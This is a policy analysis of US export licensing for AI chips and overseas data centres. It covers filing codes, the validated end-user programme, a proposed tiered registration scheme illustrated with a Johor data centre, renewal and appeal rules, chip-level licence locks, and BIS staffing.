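US law has no standard layout for these texts. The examples below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736—General Orders* and the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The general orders include a 2024 licence for sharing transistor technology and a 2025 temporary licence for dealing with certain foreign companies at least half owned by firms on US restricted lists. The 2024 rule set up the Data Center Validated End User programme, which gives approved data centres easier access to chips.

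| Part | What the drafters must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Which goods, software and know-how | The data-centre programme covers any listed item that a data centre needs, except military, missile and crime-control items |
| Eligible exporters and users | Who may send the items, and to whom | The data-centre programme covers only companies on a published list |
| Excluded uses | What the authorisation never permits | The data-centre programme rules out every activity that the US end-use controls restrict |
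| Registration | Whether companies must come forward first | A data centre applies and waits for a letter; users of the 2025 licence do neither |
| Conditions | What users must do or avoid | An approved data centre may not pass its chips to another company in the same country |
| Reports | What users tell the authority, and how often | Yearly for the transistor licence, half-yearly for data centres |
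| Records | What users keep in case officials ask | Users of the 2025 licence file no reports but must keep the usual export records |
| Duration | When the permission ends | The 2025 licence was due to last about two months, though BIS suspended it after about six weeks; the transistor licence has no end date |

The drafters must also state which legal requirements the authorisation removes. The 2025 licence removes two requirements tied to restricted lists and leaves every other rule in place. This matters for data centres because licence exceptions usually remove only three of the ten general prohibitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, those that depend on the item and its destination. The prohibition on certain end uses usually still applies.

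The five-country requirement depends on the destination, so a licence exception could remove it for new chips going to Johor. Section 744.24, the remote-access rule, is an end-use control, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably have to issue a general order to authorise rentals above 12 million TPP without individual licences, as it did when it lifted an end-use control for some chipmaking parts.

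### What a code does on a filing

Before most controlled goods leave the US, the exporter describes the shipment in the government's Automated Export System. One field holds a licence code, which identifies the permission the exporter is relying on.

BIS announced the code C73 in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), two weeks after it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. C73 stood for Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the rule's exemption for chips going to favoured countries. The filing system would accept the code for 20 categories of item and 19 countries. An exporter who entered it for H100s bound for Malaysia would have received a "fatal" error, meaning the filing had failed. The same entry for Ireland could have passed even if the Irish buyer had never signed the certificate that the exemption required, because filers did not have to enter the certificate.

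A code is a weak check on the buyer and is useful mainly because it commits the exporter to a claim. Under US regulations, anyone who uses a licence exception certifies that they meet its terms, so entering the wrong code can amount to a false statement. Officials can also search by code, for example to find every shipment that relied on one exemption in a given month.

The exemption behind C73 ended when the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The exemption for chipmakers, coded C74, survived. It is unclear whether the filing system still accepts C73, but an exporter who entered it now would be claiming an exemption that no longer exists.

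The scheme should retire codes as the US Census Bureau did in 2006, so that an auditor in 2030 can still see what an exporter claimed in 2027. When the US changed its measure of computer speed, the Bureau announced that the system would take no new shipments under C39, the old code for computers. New shipments used C53, but exporters could still correct or delete earlier filings.

Some codes require the exporter to enter further information. Thomson Reuters' *Automated Export System (AES)* describes C79, for supplying chip factories in China, which requires a licence number that the factory holds and has passed on to the exporter. This ties the shipment to a particular recipient. The system can also keep a running total of shipments under a licence. Customs and Border Protection's *Update to AESTIR Appendix A* said that from 25 September 2026 the system would reject a filing that took shipments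 under a BIS licence above 110% of the licence's value. Until then, the system had only prompted the exporter to verify the figure. A data-centre scheme could use both features, with the running total measured in TPP instead of dollars.

### Short licences for the chip trade

The temporary general licences for chips show how a government can allow a narrow activity while tightening the surrounding rules. When BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, many companies were still sending chips to China for assembly or testing before selling them elsewhere. *New BIS License Types C65* (2023) explains that the temporary licence was meant to avoid disrupting these supply chains. Companies headquartered outside China and other listed countries could keep assembling, inspecting, testing and distributing the chips there, but could not supply them to final users in China or Macau. The licence ended on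 7 April 2023, six months after the rule took effect.

BIS could instead have delayed the whole rule by six months. In its later reply to industry comments, BIS argued that this would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. The temporary licence gave assembly companies some of the benefit of a delay without letting Chinese customers keep the chips. The licence is a good model for excluded uses because it permitted one kind of work and left the rest of the ban in place.

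The coding was less successful. BIS announced C65, the code for the licence, on 15 March 2023, 23 days before the licence expired. For most of the licence's term, officials could not have used the code to find shipments made under it. In the same notice, BIS created C66 for companies with individual letters from the agency, but told them to enter C65, presumably by mistake.

In October 2023 BIS added a new temporary licence, which took effect on 17 November and was due to last until the start of 2026. It covered much the same work, and BIS reused the code C65. A search for that code therefore returns shipments made under different terms unless the official also filters by date.

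In December 2024 BIS gave the single code two end dates. According to *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), exporters could use it for AI chips until 31 December 2025, and for high-bandwidth memory and some chipmaking parts until 31 December 2026. But by May 2026 the general order containing the licence was no longer in the regulations, probably because the October 2023 rule had set its changes to that part of the regulations to lapse on 1 January 2026. An exporter who checked only the filing notice would have thought the permission for memory chips had seven months left. Each version of an authorisation should have its own code and one end date, and the filing system should take that date directly from the legal text.

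### Standing authorisations in Europe and Malaysia

Exporters across the EU can use a set of general authorisations. The broadest, EU001, covers most listed dual-use goods going to a short list of close partners, including the US, Japan and the UK. Others cover narrower cases, such as goods returning after repair or software that a company shares with its own subsidiaries. The exporter tells its national authority when it first uses one, names it on the customs declaration, and may not use it for a shipment it knows is meant for weapons of mass destruction. These authorisations have no end date. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) attributes most of the dual-use transactions it counted in 2024 to them.

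EU001 is easy to use because it depends mainly on the item and the destination, and the exporter knows both. It would suit a tier 1 data centre in Denmark. It doesn't account for facts that change after delivery, such as a new tenant, so it would be a poor model for authorising exports to data centres in Johor.

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act also takes account of a company's own checks on its sales, by letting companies with an internal compliance programme apply for a permit that covers several shipments. Each company still needs its own permit, so this is closer to a global licence than to a general authorisation. The option gives companies a reason to employ people who know the rules, and Malaysian officials would already have some experience to draw on when assessing an operator's compliance programme.

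### Approved data centres

The Data Center Validated End User programme is the closest US precedent for an operator's code. It combines a thorough check of the data centre with a general authorisation for everyone who supplies it. The applicant may be in any country where AI chips need a licence, except one under an arms embargo, and its government must give the US assurances about how the technology will be used.

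Much of the application concerns site security, but the applicant also lists its current and potential customers, unless the law prevents it, and explains how much computing each end use requires. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decides. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*, approval needs a unanimous vote, so a single department can block an applicant, while a majority can remove a company from the list of approved companies.

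Approval comes with conditions that BIS adapts to the risk, such as a limit on computing power for customers from countries of concern. Before the first shipment, the exporter collects a signed certificate from the data centre. It also sends the data centre a written notice listing the goods it ships under the authorisation. Every six months the data centre reports:

- its current inventory of controlled items
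- when each arrived and who received it
- how it is using its computing power
- who its customers are and how they use it.

The Federal Register rule sets no categories for the last two answers. One operator could write "AI services" and another could send twenty pages, so officials would struggle to compare their answers. The workload and sector questions on the Johor form would fix this.

The AI Diffusion Rule split the programme in two and added guidelines. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) assigned code C76 to companies approved to build in many countries and C77 to those approved in one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required an outside assessor to attest to the site's security each year. It banned windows in the core server areas and required either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute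 response. Companies had to report every six months how many chips they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. The guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, but the November rescission may have removed them along with the two codes.

One of the guidelines restricted the training of very large models outside the favoured countries but allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25% of the original training operations. A percentage limit avoids arguments over what counts as fine-tuning, but a fixed number of operations would be safer because a percentage allows more fine-tuning for larger models. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the limit would be 2.5 × 10^25, or 25 times the largest training job on the Johor form.

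BIS expected only about ten applications. The list of approved companies published with the 2024 rule included no data centres, only companies in China and India from the older version of the programme. It isn't clear whether BIS has approved any data centre since, so there is no record of how well the reports work. Even if the programme works for a few very large companies, four departments could hardly vet every operator with 758 chips. The scheme should adopt the programme's reports and shipment notices for most operators, and keep the full vetting for those that want an individual licence covering a large expansion.

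### Separate codes for exporters and operators

An exporter's permission covers a shipment, and the exporter usually has no further control over the chips once they arrive. The operator's responsibilities start then and last as long as the chips run, while its tenants and their work keep changing.

Exporters and operators need separate codes. If both used an exporter's code, the operator's duties would lapse on delivery, and nobody would have to report that the Chinese-owned tenant had grown. An operator's code would keep a server company in California responsible for customers in Johor that it had never heard of and could not control. The approved data-centre programme divides the work sensibly, since companies that re-export the chips report what they sent and the data centre reports what it holds and does.

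Below 12 million TPP, the operator needs no US permission to serve Chinese customers, so an operator's code that "authorised" such rentals would permit something already lawful. BIS could instead make an active registration a condition of the next shipment, so that the operator accepts continuing duties in return for easier deliveries. But this would give BIS little influence over an operator that doesn't want more chips. Malaysia could impose the duties directly on every data centre in its territory, and the US might be able to do so if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

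### Linking the two codes

The exporter relies on the operator's account of its customers, the operator relies on the exporter's account of the chips, and either account could be false. The procedure below is illustrative, though most of its steps have a precedent in US practice.

1. The operator files its declaration and receives a registration number, which records its tier, site, end date and a ceiling in TPP.
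2. The operator gives the number to the exporter, who looks it up with the authority. The exporter sees whether it is active, the address, the tier and how much room is left under the ceiling, but not the customers or the reason for the tier.
3. The exporter enters its own code and the operator's number on the customs filing. The system rejects the filing if the code doesn't match the operator's tier, the address is different or the shipment would exceed the ceiling.
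4. The operator receives a copy of the filing. Within ten days of delivery, it confirms the models and serial numbers or reports a mismatch.
5. If the authority suspends the number or moves it to a stricter tier, it immediately tells every exporter with a shipment pending.

This also stops an exporter from choosing the most convenient code, because the operator's tier has already determined it.

Suppose BIS accepted the scheme in place of its five-country licence requirement. Excluding the Chinese-owned tenant's 614 chips and the navy's 20, the Johor operator has 3,462 H100s in tier 2, totalling 54.8 million TPP. Its registration has a ceiling of 65 million. An order for 500 more H100s takes the total to 62.7 million, and the system accepts it. A different exporter, which may not know about that order, then files to send another 300. The system rejects the filing because it would take the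 total to 67.5 million.

The 10% tolerance that Customs applies to the value of individual licences would be too large here. Ten per cent of the ceiling is 6.5 million TPP, or 410 H100s, so the second order would have gone through. Some tolerance is justified for dollar values because they can change between the licence and the shipment, but the number of chips in a crate should be exact.

#### Who answers for a false statement

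An exporter that confirmed that the number was active, kept a record of the check and saw no other warning sign should not be liable if the operator had lied. It should lose this protection when it learns of the lie. In US law, General Prohibition Ten already forbids people to sell, finance, service or use an item when they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. It also bars them from relying on a licence or exception after notice that the authority has suspended or revoked it.

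The prohibition is so broad that if the authority announced only that the Johor declaration was false, the exporter would have to stop repairing the servers there, and the drug company and weather forecasters might have to stop using them. The notice should therefore list the affected serial numbers and state what innocent tenants may still do.

The exporter could also lie, for example by filing for 500 H100s and sending a faster model, or by substituting chips that someone else had smuggled. The operator can discover this by comparing the serial numbers on the filing with those on the servers in its hall. The operator should not be liable for the exporter's statement if it reports the mismatch within ten days, but it should be liable if it keeps the faster chips and says nothing.

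Linked codes do not help when both sides are lying. An exporter and an operator who had agreed to divert a shipment could file matching records, and officials would need a site visit or an informant to detect the diversion.

### A specimen set

The four codes below are illustrative. DC stands for "data centre", and the digit is the tier. The exporter would add E and the operator would add O, so a shipment to a tier 2 site would carry the code DC2-E and the number of a DC2-O registration. As before, "listed customers" have a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

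| Code | Before the operator can use it | Conditions | Operator's reports | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC1 | Register online | Keep the chips at the declared site; stay within the declared limit on training; no excluded uses; keep records for five years | Yearly | 24 months |
| DC2 | Register and pass an automatic check of names and totals | As DC1; a yearly security audit if the site is in a high-risk country or has more than 50 million TPP; restricted access to finished models from chemical or biological work | Every six months | 18 months |
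| DC3 | Wait for an official's review, within 30 days | As DC2; named customers and projects only; listed customers stay at or below 12 million TPP; usage logs open to an auditor; a site in a high-risk country that has no recent security audit must get one within six months | Every three months | 12 months |
| DC4 | Obtain an individual licence | Those in the licence | Set by the licence | Set by the licence |

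DC4 does not itself authorise any exports. The company would enter it alongside its individual licence number so that officials could find all data-centre shipments in one search.

The exporter would not file periodic reports, because each shipment already produces a customs record. For DC3, it would send the chips' serial numbers before they leave, so that an official could check them against lists of stolen or diverted chips. Its permission for each shipment would end when the operator confirmed delivery or after 90 days, whichever came first. An exporter with an unconfirmed delivery could not ship to that operator again until the chips were found.

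Operators would have to report some events before the next report is due. Under all the codes, they would have to file again before exceeding a declared limit or starting work in a sensitive domain, and report missing chips within three working days. The 2025 guidelines gave approved data centres 30 days to report a theft in transit, which is far too long because stolen goods can cross a border the same day.

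The lengths are a judgement, and reasonable drafters could choose others. Twenty-four months is shorter than many building projects, so some operators would have to renew before finishing construction. But a longer authorisation would keep old thresholds in place while the chips improved. Twelve months for DC3 is harder to justify, particularly when an operator has a three-year contract with its tenant. It is still reasonable, because those sites are in tier 3 for reasons that can change quickly, such as who pays for a project or how many chips a listed customer rents.

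In Johor, the operator could hold one DC2 registration for most of the building and one DC3 registration for both the tenant and the navy's forecasts. This would require six reports a year. A separate registration for the navy's 20 chips would raise the total to ten, but the authority could then suspend the tenant's registration without interrupting the forecasts. If the tenant's share reached 758 chips, the operator would need a licence for it and would move it to DC4, while the other registrations would continue.

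## Renewing, ending and withdrawing an authorisation

If the Johor operator's 18-month tier 2 registration expired, its 3,462 chips would still be in their racks and customers would still be using them. The chips may work for five years or more, and returning them would be difficult because the operator owns them, a lender may have a claim on them and dozens of customers may depend on them. The drafters therefore have to decide what has to stop when a permission ends.

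### What a lapse can stop

| Consequence | Effect in Johor | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| No new shipments | Installed chips keep running, but the operator can't grow | The US, by refusing exports |
| No spare parts or support | Failed chips stay broken and security updates stop | The US, through the sellers |
| No new tenants or projects | Current customers stay and spare capacity sits empty | Malaysia, or the US where the rental needs a licence |
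| An order to stop a use | One project, or the whole site, shuts down | Malaysia; the US could forbid the use but would need Malaysian help to end it |

Cutting off repairs takes effect slowly. If 3% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the building would still have 3,738 of its 4,096 chips, or 91%, after three years. A dangerous project could continue on those chips, and the lack of security updates would make every tenant's models easier to steal.

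An operator that has only missed its renewal date should not receive new shipments, take on new tenants or start new projects, but it should still receive repairs and updates. The authority should order an operator to stop a particular use only if the authority has evidence about that use.

### The Samsung and SK hynix licences

The best recent evidence on short-term authorisations comes from chip factories. Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers, have large plants in China that use American equipment. Until the end of 2025, both had Validated End User status under an older version of the data-centre programme described earlier, so suppliers could ship to the plants without individual licences.

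The US withdrew validated end-user status in BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September and effective on 31 December. A committee of several departments made the decision, and the notice gives no specific reasons and no route for an appeal. The companies affected had 120 days to get licences. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) states BIS's intention to license companies to run existing plants, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

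On 30 December, one day before the old status ended, Reuters' *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that both companies had annual licences. The plants kept running, but their permission, which previously had no end date, now lasted a year.

BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would take 495 hours, roughly a quarter of one employee's time. That estimate excludes the effect of uncertainty on investment. According to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026), the annual licences limit quantities, and US officials held up equipment that SK hynix wanted for its plant in Dalian. The officials saw a possible expansion, but the company said it was only filling an empty cleanroom it already had.

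*SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, had dropped a plan for two plants in New York state. The Dalian expansion was supposed to help pay for them. The licence delay was probably one of several causes. One source also blamed a weak market for the type of memory involved, and Solidigm says it has not decided what to do.

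Short permissions may also encourage companies to buy early. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027, even as their future access to Western tools becomes harder to predict. They may be buying tools while they still have access, although demand for memory could also explain the spending. They had reason to worry about access, since Kwon (2026) of the South Korean outlet iNews24 wrote in December that permission for 2027 deliveries had reportedly not yet come.

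The dispute over the cleanroom could easily recur in Johor, where an operator might have an empty hall with its power already connected. The ceiling on the operator's registration would settle whether filling that hall counts as "running" the data centre or expanding it. Anything up to 65 million TPP counts as running it, and anything above that counts as expanding it. The ceiling also covers repairs, so an operator that replaces a broken H100 with a chip twice as fast uses up more of it.

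### Choosing the length

The authority wants short permissions because its rules go out of date. Suppose it tightens the conditions for tier 2 but lets existing registrations finish on their old terms. If companies had registered at a steady rate, the average site would keep the old terms for another nine months with 18-month registrations, or two and a half years with five-year registrations.

The operator and its lenders want long ones. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, and the buildings last much longer. A five-year loan would outlast three renewals of an 18-month registration, or four of a 12-month one. If a lender gave each renewal a 95% chance, independently of the others, the chance of getting through them all would be

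0.95^3 ≈ 86% for the 18-month registration

0.95^4 ≈ 81% for the 12-month registration

An honest operator might know that its own chances were much better, but the lender has to price the loan on what it can see. The lender could charge more interest or refuse to lend against the chips.

One option is to set different time limits for growth and existing uses. The registration would still last 12, 18 or 24 months, after which the operator could not add chips, customers or projects without renewing. The authority would also promise to let the operator continue any use the authority had already accepted for five years from delivery. The promise would hold only while the operator kept reporting, its declaration remained true and no use fell into tier 4.

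This would leave some customers on outdated terms for years, which could be a problem if the authority discovered a new danger. The authority could keep a power to end the promise early for a stated security reason, but lenders would trust the promise less if it used that power often. The arrangement is still better than requiring annual permission for everything, which puts a weather service's existing forecasts at risk whenever officials are slow.

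### Three ways to renew

A fixed end date is the simplest option, because everyone knows when the permission ends and the authority must review the site again. But if every registration ended on 31 December, as the old status of the Korean plants did, officials would face a year's applications at once. Counting the period from each operator's registration date would spread out the work.

Under automatic renewal, an operator that has filed its reports and passed any audit gets another term without a decision by an official. This puts little burden on honest operators, but a dishonest operator can also have a clean record. The hypothetical check described earlier catches 70% of false declarations. If its results were independent each time, only 0.3^3, or 2.7%, of false declarations would go undetected through three rounds. But repeated checks of the same documents are not independent, so the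 true figure could be close to 30%.

A review triggered by a change of use focuses officials' time on cases where the risk has changed. But it depends on the operator noticing the change and reporting it. It is also not triggered by changes outside the site, such as better software that lets the same chips run a more dangerous model.

These methods work best together. Tier 1 and tier 2 registrations could renew automatically once, after which the operator would have to file a complete new declaration. An official would review every tier 3 renewal. In every tier, a change of use would require the operator to file again immediately, even if renewal was not yet due.

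The scheme also needs a rule for when the authority has not decided on a renewal by the end date. Under ordinary American administrative law, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while an agency considers a renewal application that arrived on time, but the 2018 export control Act exempts BIS from that provision. The drafters could write their own version, under which an operator that applies at least 60 days before the end date keeps its permission until the authority decides. The operator could not expand in the meantime, which gives it a reason not to stall by sending incomplete forms.

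### Changing the rules for everyone

Sometimes the authority changes the conditions for a whole class of operators, including many that did nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security has handled these changes in several ways.

The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, but it gave data centres already above the threshold 90 days' relief. It also had a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying goods already in transit, according to Morrison Foerster. This clause makes sense because a shipper can hardly comply with a rule published after its goods have left.

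Applying for a licence within the 90-day period is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to choose between dropping a customer and risking future shipments, even if BIS would have approved the licence a week later.

BIS took a looser approach in its guidance of 31 May 2026 on sales to companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country. Some data centres might already have had chips they should not have received. Rosenbaum and Levitt report that BIS said "bona fide operators" need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". This kept data centres running and, because it covered servicing, avoided the slow decay described above. But BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when the notice might come, so a lender could hardly rely on this assurance for a five-year loan.

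The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule had the most carefully staged deadlines. Companies had four months to comply with most of it, but some security duties for approved data centres would begin only in January 2026 (JD Supra, 2025). The extra time was sensible because rebuilding a server hall takes longer than learning new paperwork, but whether a year was enough was never tested.

A data-centre scheme could follow the same principle. It would allow 30 days for goods in transit, 90 days for operators to file new paperwork and a year for them to make physical changes. If an operator applied on time, its existing uses would remain lawful until the authority decided. There would be no transition period for work on weapons.

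### Suspension, revocation and appeal

Suspension pauses a permission while officials investigate, and revocation ends it. The US export regulations let BIS revise, suspend or revoke both licences and licence exceptions without notice. Acting without notice is useful when a shipment is about to leave for a missile factory, but it is harder to justify when a data centre has sixty customers and only one is under suspicion.

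The more harm a decision would cause, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A single flag from an automatic check should justify only a request for billing logs. A specific contradiction, such as a bill for 822 chips when the operator declared 614, could justify suspending new shipments and the customer concerned. Before revoking the registration, the authority should have to find that the operator broke a condition or made a false statement, and give the operator a chance to reply.

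American law already has an appeal procedure for many export decisions. The affected company generally has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, and the decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary pauses it. The procedure doesn't cover changes to the regulations. BIS removed the Korean companies' plants by amending a list in the regulations, so the companies arguably could not have appealed. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of court review.

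An appeal to the head of the same agency is quick but not very independent. The scheme could instead use a small panel from other departments, whose members have security clearance to see any secret evidence. The operator would receive at least a summary of the reasons for the decision so that it could respond to them.

### Chips that need a renewed licence to run

The gap between a permission that expires and a chip that keeps working has led some researchers to propose putting the expiry date in the chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie describes "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. A version of it could run as follows:

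1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and installs a public key, which lets the chip recognise the authority's signature.
2. The authority signs a licence that names the chip and gives it an allowance of operations or running hours.
3. The chip counts down as it works, storing the count where the operator can't reset it.
4. Before the allowance runs out, the operator loads a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection for this, because it can check the signature itself.
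5. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

An allowance of operations large enough for 90 days at full speed would last 225 days on a chip running at 40% of its peak. An allowance of running hours would work more like a fixed expiry date, though a chip would use none of it while switched off, even for months.

Petrie argues that manufacturers could add a basic version to some existing chips through a software update within about a year, and that public documents suggest the H100 has the necessary security features. Intel already sells server processors with functions that customers unlock using a signed licence, so parts of the method are ordinary commercial practice. But no major AI chip is known to require a government's licence to keep running. Petrie acknowledges that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat the lock without new hardware to prevent it. An operator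 planning to cheat could also refuse the update on chips it already owned.

Reliability is a practical worry. Suppose one renewal in a thousand fails. In a training job on 512 chips, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999^512 ≈ 40%

and one stopped chip can halt the whole job. Operators could avoid most of this trouble by loading each licence weeks early, and a chip that slowed down before stopping would give staff time to fix it.

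The signing key would also be an attractive target. A thief who stole it could license smuggled chips for years, and an attacker who blocked the authority from signing could eventually stop data centres around the world. Offline licences limit the danger of a blocked authority, because each chip keeps working until its current allowance runs out.

The hardest objection to answer is that a hospital in Malaysia would depend on officials in Washington, who might withhold renewals during an unrelated trade dispute. Foreign buyers might also fear that the chips contain a hidden off switch, and choose slower chips without one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any and publicly opposed building "kill switches" into chips. If renewal required signatures from any two of three bodies, for example an American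 agency, a Malaysian agency and an independent one, no single government could cut the hospital off.

A perfect lock would work well against diversion, because chips smuggled to Shenzhen would run out of allowance. But even a perfect lock would do much less about a change of use. If the authority let the licences for the Chinese-owned tenant's 614 chips expire, the operator could move that tenant's work to other chips in the same hall. The authority would still need the paper registration, which names customers and projects, to deal with changes of use.

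### Johor in month eight

Suppose the operator's registrations began on 1 January 2027. On Monday 2 August, its Chinese-owned tenant announces a new project that would switch 100 of its 614 chips from running a chatbot to training a model that finds unknown flaws in popular software. No chip moves, and the tenant's total stays at 9.7 million TPP, below the US threshold. But the entry for cyber work on the form was "none", and the tenant's DC3 registration covers only named projects.

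| Party | What it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | File an amended declaration, because it rents more than 190 chips | Before the project starts |
| Operator | Amend its own declaration and keep the project off its chips until it gets an answer | Before the project starts |
| Exporter | Nothing, as no shipment is involved | None |
| Official | Approve the project, refuse it or ask for more information | 1 September, if both filings arrive on 2 August |

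During the review, the tenant can keep running its chatbot on all 614 chips. The review concerns only one project, so the navy's forecasts also continue, even though they share the tenant's registration. Customers in tier 2 do not need to be told about the review.

The official would ask who pays for the work and who will be told about the flaws. If the model is for the company's own security team, which will report each flaw to the software's maker, the official could approve the project on condition that the team keeps records of its reports. If the tenant won't name the recipients, the official should refuse. If the official hasn't answered by 1 September, the project still has to wait, because silence should not count as approval for sensitive work. The operator could go ahead with an ordinary change, such as more training within the published limit, if the official hasn't answered after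 30 days.

After a refusal, the tenant or the operator would have 30 days to appeal to the panel, which would then have 45 days to decide. The chatbot would keep running during both periods.

If the tenant had instead started the project secretly in June and the operator had found out on Tuesday 10 August, the operator would have to stop the project, preserve the logs and tell the authority within three working days, by Friday 13 August. The authority could then suspend the tenant while it investigated. If it found that the tenant had lied, the tenant's work would move to tier 4 for five years, and even the chatbot would need an individual licence. The operator would keep its other registrations if it had reported promptly and ignored no warning signs.

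An approved change should not reset the expiry date. Otherwise an operator could avoid renewal indefinitely by filing a trivial amendment every few months. The tenant's registration would still end on 31 December, and the operator would have to apply for renewal by 1 November to keep it in force while officials decided.

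## Weighing speed, cost and security

If the Johor operator rented out all 4,096 of its chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would earn about $197,000 a day. A 62-day wait for a licence, the US average in 2025, would therefore postpone about $12.2 million of income. The scheme would spare most operators that wait, but officials would have to accept that some chips would leave before anyone had read the declaration closely.

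### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, taking an average of 38 days and denying 2% of them, according to Marine Link. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 60 days for 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when BIS handled about 30,500 applications. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore came before the present administration took office. Critics often compare only 2023 and 2025, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and that comparison doesn't show when the slowdown happened.

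The average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so one still undecided after eighteen months isn't counted. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. In early 2026 CSIS surveyed 31 US technology exporters, and 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, though CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* acknowledges that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* gives a shorter average, based on figures from chip-industry members, of 76 days for chips going to allies in the first half of 2025.

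BIS's licensing slowdown may come from a shortage of staff or from unsettled policy, and the two need different remedies. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reports that about a fifth of the licensing staff have left, and BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, which suggests a staff shortage. However, several firms told CSIS that applications, mainly for China, seemed to stop at the final stage until BIS's leaders settled a policy. More reviewers wouldn't shorten that wait, and a general authorisation would do so only if the leaders agreed on its conditions in advance.

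Individual review can be faster. Britain closed 66% of its individual licence applications within 20 working days in the first quarter of 2026, and 92% within 60, according to the government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. But Britain handles about a third as many cases as the US, and probably fewer difficult ones involving AI chips.

### What general authorisations save

EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, and the European Commission counted 133,470 authorisations and notifications.

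| Type of permission | Number | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general authorisations | 89,388 | €9 billion | About €100,000 |
| National general authorisations | 23,406 | At most €8.1 billion | At most €350,000 |
| Individual authorisations | 18,549 | €24 billion | About €1.3 million |
| Global authorisations | At most 2,127 | €36.5 billion | At least €17 million |

General authorisations covered about 85% of the transactions, and staff numbers stayed about the same as in 2023. That is encouraging for a scheme meant to spare officials routine work. However, the last column shows that the typical general authorisation covers a small sale. The servers in Johor would cost about $200 million, and European officials usually want to see an application before permitting anything close to that size.

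The US has had a similar experience with exemptions. After BIS relaxed defence-related requirements for Australia and the UK, applications for the two countries fell by about half in the first three months of 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025).

### Money and people at BIS

BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $235 million (Torres, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*).

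Most of the new staff would be investigators. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. He also asked for 38 engineers and technical experts for the side of BIS that handles licences, but they would mainly support enforcement. The new staff would suit the scheme's audits better than its reviews.

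Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) urged Congress to approve the request, and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports the Commerce Secretary's argument that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than its annual budget. But reviewers who stop a bad sale bring in no fines, so this argument is a stronger case for hiring investigators than for hiring the reviewers the scheme would need first.

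GAO found that BIS works out its staffing needs one year at a time and has no long-term plan. In December 2025 the Commerce Department told GAO that it would not respond further to the recommendation to write one.

### A staffing calculation

The numbers below are assumptions, except in two comparisons with real figures. An authority receives 1,000 declarations a year, one per site. It audits the 112 that its automatic check flags and 40 others chosen at random, as in the earlier example. One official works 1,600 hours a year.

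| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 declarations and reports | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Tier 2 declarations and reports | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Tier 3 reviews and reports | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Tier 4 individual licences | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Audits | 152 | 40 | 6,080 |
| Total | | | 13,780 |

That is 8.6 full-time officials. If every review took twice as long, the authority would need 13.4.

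Even if all 585 people at BIS had worked only on licence applications in 2025, they could have spent only about 31 hours on each of that year's 30,500 applications. For comparison, the last row of the next table assumes that every site needs an individual licence, which takes 30 hours for each ordinary site and 60 for each of the 50 riskiest.

| Sites in tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Review hours | Hours with audits | Officials |
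|---|---|---|---|
| 700, 200, 80, 20 | 4,300 | 10,380 | 6.5 |
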